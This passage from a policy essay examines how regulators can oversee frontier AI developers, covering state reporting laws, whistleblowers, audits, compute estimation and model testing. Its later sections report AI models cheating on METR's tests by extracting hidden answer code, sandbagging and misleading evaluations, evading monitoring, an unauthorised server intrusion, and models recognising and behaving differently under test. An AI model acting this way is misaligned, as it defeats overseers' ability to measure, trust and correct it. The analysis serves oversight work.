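The laws require developers to report a *critical safety incident*, which usually means that somebody has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has materialised. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if no harm results, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This part of the definition covers internal models and could give the state an early warning.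 However, it would not obviously cover an agent that breaks into another company's servers without deceiving its own developer.

California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York's law uses the same test as Illinois's but also refers to when the developer *determines* that an incident has occurred, so a developer might argue that it can wait until it is certain. Illinois's wording is better. OpenAI spent 29 days checking the facts about its Medicare intrusion, and a developer that did the same with a critical safety incident in Illinois would clearly miss the deadline.

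In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

### If the developer says nothing

None of the three acts gives an agency the power to demand test results, question staff or examine a model. The attorneys general may be able to investigate under other state laws, but they would need a reason to start. Under these acts, they can sue a large developer that doesn't send a required document, doesn't report an incident, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. After notice and a hearing, the agencies in New York and Illinois can also charge a developer $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement.

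Suppose a large developer sends none of the four summaries of its internal risk assessments due in a year. If a court treated each missing summary as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $4 million in California and $10 million in New York or Illinois, where going unregistered all year would add $365,000. The developer in the British example, whose new model earned it an extra £10 million a day, would recover any of these sums in about a day.

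New York's act forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model without registering, much as a licensing law would, but the only penalties are financial. None of the acts lets the state order a developer to stop using a model, or presume that a model is dangerous because its developer withholds information. Most of the pressure to comply will therefore come from the bad publicity of a lawsuit, which matters less to a company with no customers.

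### Employees

The states will therefore depend heavily on people who already know what the developer is doing. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, or to use contracts that would stop them from doing so. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

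California's SB 53 already requires this internal channel, with the same updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an Illinois improvement on California's law. Illinois' act omits California's rules on the burden of proof and lawyers' fees. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on more general laws.

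The special protections in California and Illinois cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules computing jobs might be the first to notice that a model has passed 10²⁶ operations, but he would probably not be covered. Under SB 53, he would keep whatever protection California's general whistleblower law gives employees who report violations.

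Contractors are in a similar position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, says that whether whistleblower protections cover contractors is a central question for AI. It says that covering them may strengthen accountability but would require developers to set up more reporting channels. The case for covering them is strong here, because outside testers are among the few people who see a model before release. Giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment under SB 53, so a developer can use outside testers without having to publish anything about the model.

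Bommasani and colleagues also warn that many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal acts, whereas releasing a model in breach of the developer's own safety policy may be dangerous but legal. SB 53 solves much of this problem by making it illegal for a large developer to break its published framework.

A rough calculation suggests how much employees might reveal. If n people know about an undeclared model and each has a chance r of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

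1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If 30 people each have a 2% chance of speaking up, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is 45%. With 200 people, it is 98%. The true figures are probably lower, because colleagues share the same loyalties, valuable shares in the company and fear of being identified. A developer can also reduce the chance by telling few people about the model, though that makes the model harder to use for much of the company's work.

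A maximum fine of $1 million won't deter a rich developer, even if an employee is certain to report the model. The report matters more than the fine because the state learns from it which company to investigate and what to ask for.

### Auditors

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill also required one until an amendment removed the requirement.

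From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor each year to check that it complies with the rules on frameworks, public reports and summaries of internal risk. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on what the audit finds.

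The audit should be the first real check on whether the summaries match the assessments behind them. But it doesn't cover incident reports, and the auditor isn't asked to decide whether a model is dangerous. The developer also chooses the auditor, so it could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These are reasonable ways to protect secrets, but they make it harder for the auditor to prove later that a document existed. The act should therefore require the developer to preserve every document the auditor has read.

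More strangely, the auditor reports to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send that same copy to the state. Officials may therefore never see the passages that matter most. The act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the legislature could safely have required the auditor to send the unredacted report directly to the state.

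### Customers and outside researchers

Customers can reveal a lot about a model. If it gives dangerous advice, one of them will eventually post the conversation online. Outside researchers can test it too, although Bommasani and colleagues report that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so researchers who do it risk bans or legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection from these penalties.

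Even when a model is released, customers may not see most of what its developer knows about it. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of developers' transparency about their released models. On average, developers scored 47% on risks, 31% on how they reduced those risks, and 15% on the models' effects on society.

A model that is never released has no customers to complain about it. Anyone harmed by one can report a critical safety incident to any of the three states, but they may not know that an AI model caused the harm, or which company's model it was.

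### xAI's case against disclosure

Developers can object that some of these laws force them to give away secrets or speak against their will. The most developed version of this argument is in a lawsuit over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. AB 2013 doesn't cover purely internal models, but the courts' reasoning could affect laws that do.

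xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's Attorney General in December 2025, just before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that its choice of training data is valuable because competitors don't know it. Forcing the company to publish that information would therefore amount to taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argued that the law compels speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague for a developer to know what to disclose.

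The state replied that consumers have an interest in knowing how developers train their models. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Brittain (2026), in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that the judge found xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

The judge accepted that xAI was entitled to sue. California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against the company, which was enough to establish a credible threat, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. But he found its property claim too abstract. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that he acknowledged training data could be a trade secret, but said xAI had not shown that its datasets or methods were unusually sensitive compared with its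 competitors'. He also agreed with the state that the summaries could help users decide whether to trust a model.

Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, supported disclosure in a brief filed on 22 July, and argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that technology companies control information about how their systems work too tightly.

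xAI's point about secrecy has some force, because nobody can make a published secret secret again. But its argument would have been more convincing if it had identified what a summary would give away. The companies that challenged Ofcom's requests lost partly for a similar reason. LawAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. Either a developer can summarise its data without losing anything important, or the summaries are too vague to tell the public much.

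The reports on internal use should be easier to defend against the property argument, because developers send them to the state in confidence and all three laws exempt them from public records requests. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can give even sensitive commercial information to a government at little risk, provided the government keeps it secure.

Confidentiality doesn't resolve the First Amendment argument, since the state would still be making a company say something. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the rule isn't unduly burdensome. A developer's estimate of whether its model could cause a catastrophe is partly an opinion, and a court might hesitate to compel it. The states would have a stronger case for asking which models a developer uses internally,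 when it trained them and how much computing power it used. They also need those facts to establish jurisdiction.

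## Estimating training compute without the developer's figures

If a developer won't say how much compute it used to train a model, an overseer can try to estimate the total from other evidence. The estimate rarely needs to be exact, because the legal question is usually whether the total exceeds a threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ FLOP in California, New York and Illinois. For many large models, even a very rough estimate is enough to answer that.

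### What happens above the threshold

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the AI Act's text as it stood in July 2026, keeps the original training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has *high-impact capabilities*, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It then classes the model as one with systemic risk, and the provider takes on the extra duties in Article 55.

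A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, since they have to allocate computing resources in advance. The notification should give the total to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

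A provider can argue in its notification that its model, as an exception, presents no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark scores well below those of the best models, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. A weak model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a decent chance of avoiding the classification, while one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP has very little. Good safeguards don't count, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk rather than proof that there is none. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments, so a provider can't delay them by making bad ones.

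If a provider doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission learns about the model anyway, it can designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the provider for not notifying. The duties then run from the day the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, such as the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. The annex lets it judge training compute from the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption. Under this route, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

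A developer has a reason to hide its compute figures, because doing so can delay the start of its duties. For example, a developer might release a model in January without notifying anyone, and the Commission might designate the model in October. If the Commission can show that the model was already above 10²⁵ FLOP at release, the developer must explain nine months of missed duties. If the Commission has to rely on Annex XIII, the duties start in October.

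Article 52 refers to the Commission becoming "aware" of a model that presents systemic risks, but doesn't specify how much evidence the Commission needs. A best guess slightly above the threshold probably isn't enough, but an estimate whose whole range lies above it should be, especially as the provider can refute a wrong estimate by producing its records.

### Two formulas

One method starts from the model. Its *parameters* are the numbers it learns in training, and *tokens* are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. With P parameters and D tokens, the total is

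C ≈ 6 × P × D.

The other method starts from the hardware. If N chips with a peak speed of H operations a second run for L seconds and achieve on average a share U of that peak (their *utilisation*), the total is

C = N × H × U × L.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful test because Meta published its main figures. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own paper, the model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

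6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is also the total that Meta reported. The match is less impressive than it looks, since Meta may have used the same formula.

*Llama 3 Paper*, an online review of Meta's paper, reports that Meta used up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 38–43% utilisation. The European Commission puts the H100's peak speed at 989 × 10¹² operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 chips perform about 5.5 × 10²³ operations a day, so reaching Meta's total would take about 70 days. That is a plausible length for such a run, but only the actual dates could confirm it.

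The first formula can greatly overestimate the training compute of a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper about training data, therefore counts only the active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, uses 13 billion for each token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An overseer that counted all 400 billion would get 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and conclude that the model was at about four times the EU threshold, when it is well below it. The overseer needs to know the model's design before it can trust this formula.

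### What the law counts

The legal total can also differ from the result of either formula. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the total includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating *synthetic data*, which is training material that a model has produced. The guidelines add that a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible.

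This rule can determine whether a model is above the threshold. A hypothetical developer trains a model with 80 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then has the model write 20 trillion more tokens, keeps the best 2 trillion and trains on those. Writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one.

| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
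| Writing 20 trillion tokens | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Training on the best 2 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 1.14 × 10²⁵ |

Without the 18 trillion discarded tokens, the total would be only about 8.5 × 10²⁴. Nobody outside the company has seen those tokens, so an overseer who estimated compute from the model's size and final training data would wrongly place the model below the threshold.

An estimate based on the hardware tends to be too high because it includes everything that ran on the chips, even the safety tests and failed experiments that the guidelines exclude.

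The guidelines also leave out the training of any larger model used for *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate a big one. A developer could spend 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a model that it keeps to itself, then sell a distilled version that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The product would be below the threshold, even though much of its ability came from a run that used 20 times the threshold. The Commission could reply that the larger model is also on the market, because the guidelines treat an internal model that way if the developer uses it for processes that are essential to a product or service for others. It is debatable whether training the product is such a process.

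### When the hardware facts are unknown

If Meta had published nothing about Llama, an overseer might still learn from the supplier that Meta had 16,000 H100 chips, but would have to guess how long the training run lasted and how efficiently the chips worked. A cautious overseer might allow for 60 to 120 days and a utilisation of 30–50%. The table gives the resulting estimates in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

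| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 40% | 3.3 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.2 | 8.2 |

The highest estimate in the table is more than three times the lowest, but the overseer can answer both legal questions without knowing the exact total. Every estimate is above 10²⁵, so the EU presumption applies, and below 10²⁶, so the American state laws don't cover the model.

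The overseer should also check how wrong its assumptions would have to be to change the answer. At 30% utilisation, 16,000 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 24 days. A developer that disputed the EU classification would therefore have to show that the run was much shorter than two months, or that most of the chips were doing something else. If either were true, the developer could easily prove it from its records.

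A different threshold might make the same estimate useless. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's figure to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to one by April 2026. If the Commission chose 5 × 10²⁵, three of the nine estimates in the table would be above the threshold and six below, so the overseer would need the developer's help again.

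### A model near the threshold

For a smaller developer with 4,000 of the same chips, the same uncertainty about time and utilisation gives an estimate of 0.6 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If every combination of time and utilisation within their ranges is equally likely, there is about a 75% chance that the model is above the EU threshold. That gives an overseer good reason to question the developer but weak grounds for a fine.

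Learning only one of the missing facts doesn't settle whether the model crossed the threshold. If the overseer learns that the run lasted 90 days, the range narrows to 0.9–1.5 × 10²⁵. If it learns instead that utilisation was 40%, the range is 0.8–1.6 × 10²⁵. With both facts, the estimate is 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the model crossed the threshold after about 73 days.

A developer's refusal to share its records can help overseers estimate its training compute. Suppose 90% of developers below the threshold would share their records when asked, since this would free them from the extra duties, but only 40% of those above it would. A refusal would then raise the probability that this developer's model is above the threshold from 75% to about 95%. These response rates are invented, and a developer below the threshold might refuse because rivals could learn a lot about its costs from its computing bill.

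Even an honest report may not settle whether a model exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The European Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. The Commission should ask providers in that range for the records behind their figure. If the records don't settle it, the Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII, although the duties would then start later.

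Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a default threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, a threshold based on Meta's real figure would be nearly four times as high. The default disadvantages the modifying company, which may have withheld nothing, and puts little pressure on the original developer, which has the figure.

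### Grading the evidence

Public estimates can give overseers some help. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains a database of notable models with their estimated training compute. Kumar and Manning (2025) used that database for a forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They put the training compute of Google's closed model Gemini Ultra, the largest of 2023, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure could be more than four times too high and EU law would still classify the model the same way.

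Kumar and Manning cite Epoch's count of about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. An overseer could use Epoch's database to list developers that should have notified it. But the database includes only models that meet a test of importance, such as heavy use or a training cost above $1 million. It also lags behind releases by a few months, so an overseer can't rely on finding a model there in its first weeks on sale. A purely internal model is unlikely to appear at all.

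Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover a median of 14–16 new models a year, which would keep an overseer's workload steady. But it would make estimation harder, because the overseer would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer might not have disclosed.

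*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that overseers could copy for working with data of mixed quality. The researchers estimated the carbon emissions from training 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, where fewer than 0.2% of repositories fill in the field for emissions. They sorted the models into three tiers by how much their developers disclosed. In the first tier, developers disclosed enough for the researchers to check an estimate in several ways. In the second, developers disclosed only some of the facts, so the researchers filled the gaps using patterns from the first tier. In the third, developers disclosed almost nothing usable, so the researchers made rough assumptions.

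The total came to about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000 (40%). Many individual errors cancel out in that sum, so the margin for a single model in the third tier is presumably much wider. An overseer usually needs to know about a single model.

The method also assumes that models with missing data resemble those with good data. This assumption is fairly safe on a site where people mostly leave fields blank because filling them in is a chore. It is less safe for large developers that keep their figures secret, since those with the biggest training runs may have the most reason to do so.

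An overseer could grade its own evidence in a similar way and let the grade limit what it does with the result.

| What the overseer has | How it estimates | What the estimate can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Full records of the model, data and hardware | Both formulas, checked against each other | A fine for failing to notify |
| Some facts, such as the number of chips | Ranges from comparable models for the rest | Designation, if the whole range is above the threshold |
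| Only the model's price or performance | A rough guess | A request for information |

Some of these facts can come from other companies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites proposals to make cloud companies identify their customers and keep records for regulators. With those records, an overseer could move many models from the bottom row to the middle one. If a developer owns its data centres and doesn't need a cloud company, its electricity supply could provide evidence instead.

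Wang and colleagues convert computing into electricity use, and an overseer could do the reverse. For example, a data centre might use 30 gigawatt-hours during a training run. If each chip and its share of the server draws one kilowatt, and cooling and other overheads multiply this by 1.2 to 1.7 (the range that Wang and colleagues give), the chips ran for a total of 18 to 25 million hours. For H100s at 30–50% utilisation, that comes to 1.9–4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The overseer doesn't have to know how many chips there were. But if the data centre was also serving customers at the time, the training run used less compute than this, and the overseer would have to find out how much less.

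### What the right number leaves out

Even an exact figure for training compute is weak evidence of what a model can do, because two models trained with the same compute can differ a great deal in capability. The European Commission's recital calls training compute only one of the relevant approximations of capability, and notes that better algorithms will require changes to the threshold. Meta attributed Llama 3's improvement over Llama 2 to better and more varied data as well as to greater scale.

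The figure also doesn't show what safeguards a model has. A developer's internal "helpful-only" version may have almost the same training compute as the version it sells. A company that fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards may not use enough compute to become a provider under the guidelines.

Other gains come when people use the model. Ansari describes how a model can do better by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, and how developers can turn a modest model into a powerful agent by giving it tools and a lasting memory. None of this adds to its training compute. If a model has a 3% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts and a 95% chance in 100. The user still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for code that either runs or doesn't, and much harder for a laboratory procedure.

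Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute when answering. If so, a developer could reach that capability with a tenth of the training compute that triggers the EU presumption. It could report its true figure and still fall below the threshold.

Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful for picking out models that may be dangerous but can't be the only form of regulation. That seems right, and the AI Act partly allows for it. Its threshold doesn't account for what happens after training, but when the Commission designates a model, it may consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission could therefore designate a highly capable model that took only 10²⁴ FLOP to train. To justify this, it would need evidence of what the model can do, which neither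 formula provides.

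## Testing a model without the developer's full cooperation

The most direct way to learn what a model can do is to test it. If it helps a tester do something dangerous, the overseer knows that it can, whatever the developer says. If it doesn't help, the overseer has learned much less, because a better prompt or a more patient tester might have succeeded. In 2024 METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than the best public models it had tested, but "could not confidently upper-bound" what the model could do. The American and British government AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) called their tests of its successor, o1, a partial assessment and said that judging the risk would require other evidence.

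### What each kind of access can show

An overseer that gets no cooperation can still open an account and test the product as a customer, but it needs the developer's help to get any further access. With only a customer's access, it can't tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous request could have carried it out, and usage limits may keep its sample too small.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With *black-box* access, evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. *Grey-box* access also lets them see or change some of the model's internals, and *white-box* access extends this to all of them.

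| What the overseer gets | What it can find out |
|---|---|
| Public interface (black-box) | Whether the product does something dangerous in the cases tested |
| Version without safeguards (black-box) | Whether refusals were hiding a capability |
| Reasoning traces (black-box) | Whether the model failed, refused or cheated, as far as its written reasoning is honest |
| Retraining and the probability of each possible answer (grey-box) | What an attacker could get by retraining the model, and how often it gives rare answers |
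| Weights and internal activity (white-box) | Whether it has abilities or behaviour that ordinary questions miss |
| Training and company records | What the developer knew, and whether its own tests agree with the overseer's |

An overseer needs both records and access to the model. Even with all the training data, evaluators who have only black-box access will probably miss a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some non-public information, including how they used those models. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines a risk report by Anthropic, METR tries to mark every conclusion that relies on non-public evidence. Overseers should do the same, so that readers can tell which findings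 they have to take on trust.

Evaluators also need time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with two Claude models in 2025. They say evaluators with less than three weeks usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Developers have reasonable grounds for limiting access. Someone can infer a model's size and design from its answer probabilities, and deeper access could help them copy the model. A developer can reduce these risks by requiring evaluators to work on its premises or through a controlled interface. But as of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. If no developer grants it, one developer's refusal is almost no evidence of whether its model is dangerous.

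The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, wants the European Commission to have this deeper access. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supports this by quoting METR's April 2025 report on OpenAI's o3 model. METR said that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had "limited access to information" needed to interpret the results. The Decoder adds that o3 had been willing to mislead the tests to get a better score.

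The o3 case is a better argument for access to reasoning traces than for access to weights. By Uuk's own account, METR couldn't have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning. The argument for access to weights comes mainly from research on open models, where white-box methods have been the most useful for finding hidden behaviour.

Uuk also asks for two versions of each model, one with safeguards and one without. An overseer needs both to assess the risk from the product and what an attacker would have after getting past its safeguards. The Commission can now demand any access that a provider's employees have, which should include a version without safeguards if staff use one.

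### Three results for one model

METR couldn't measure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, even though OpenAI gave METR a good deal of access to the model in June 2026. That access included the model's raw reasoning, written answers to METR's questions, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

METR was trying to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the horizon in three ways.

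| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

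A smaller example shows why the treatment of cheating can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 50%, but only four tasks remain, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

An overseer should not use the 270-hour figure, even as a cautious worst case. It is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tests, and it counts finding the answer key as if the model had done the work. Finding the answer key is a worrying skill, but an overseer should report it separately rather than convert it into hours of software engineering.

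Choosing the worst figure would also penalise developers for poor tests, because the interval widens when evaluators have less data. The upper end of the middle estimate is already more than five years of full-time work. The Federal Circuit objected to the Thai shrimp exporter's rate because nothing connected it to the company's real sales. That objection applies even more strongly here, since OpenAI had cooperated.

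The lowest figure may also be wrong, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, which would make the figure too low. It is best to fix the tasks and run them again. If there isn't time, the overseer should record the horizon as unknown and decide what the developer may do in the meantime.

METR used other evidence, the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to judge that Sol's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond those of the best existing models. An overseer without the developer's cooperation would have had only the trend to rely on.

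OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR was partly reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But that monitoring had missed the Medicare intrusion a week before METR's report. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. METR could hardly have discovered these gaps by testing Sol. It says that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

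### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the tests work properly and the model passes all of them. Let p be the probability that it fails in any one use, for example by giving dangerous instructions, and let n be the number of independent tests. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this equal to 5%:

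(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to ten a day, the overseer would need 3 million tests without a failure. At 1,000 short answers a minute, this would take about two days, but if each test is an eight-hour task for an agent, it would take 24 million hours of running time.

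The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. An evaluator might write 30 scenarios and reword each one 100 times. If the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the evaluator has in effect run 30 tests, and the limit is about 10% rather than 0.1%.

The tests must also resemble real use. Safe answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who tries thousands of wordings and needs only one to work. More fundamentally, the model has to behave the same way in real use as it does during testing.

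### Models that recognise a test

Models are now fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

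The experiment shows that models can recognise a test when asked to. Li and colleagues say it is an open question whether models act on this without being asked. There is some evidence that they often don't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise.

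A model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked at the internal activity of six models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from real ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use because it thinks someone is watching. It may also behave worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters, and an overseer could then restrict a model that is harmless in use.

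Suppose a model recognises a share s of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Those tests reveal nothing about how it behaves in use, so the limit on the failure rate becomes

3 / (n × (1 − s)).

With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them, 1% if it recognises 90%, and 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. The overseer doesn't know what share the model recognises, and asking it may not help, because a model that hides its abilities might also hide that it recognised the tests.

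White-box access could help here. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This experiment is a stronger argument for access to weights than the o3 evaluation, although the researchers had created the problem themselves and knew what to look for.

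Anthropic reported in 2026 that an outside evaluator had declined to assess whether one of its models was *aligned* (whether it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend). According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The evaluator was right to decline, because an overseer might have relied on a favourable assessment. But an overseer that needed the answer would have had no assessment to rely on, even though nobody had withheld anything.

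### When the developer doesn't know either

An AI developer may search every record it has and still not know what its model can do, whereas Nippon Steel could have answered Commerce by asking its factories. Barnett and Thiergart point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that developers don't design a model's abilities one by one. The abilities emerge in training, so developers don't learn about them until they test the model, "and sometimes not even then".

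An adverse inference makes little sense in that situation, because the developer has no information to share. Drawing one can't make the developer more forthcoming, and only penalizes it for not knowing something it may have had no way to find out.

An adverse inference is fair if the law required a test that would have given the answer, or if the developer refuses to hand over transcripts, logs or an existing version of the model that has no safeguards. But if no known method can show whether the model hides abilities during tests, the overseer shouldn't draw an adverse inference just because the developer can't say.

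The public faces the same danger whether the developer is hiding something or simply doesn't know. A default rule can deal with both cases.

### Making the developer show that the model is safe

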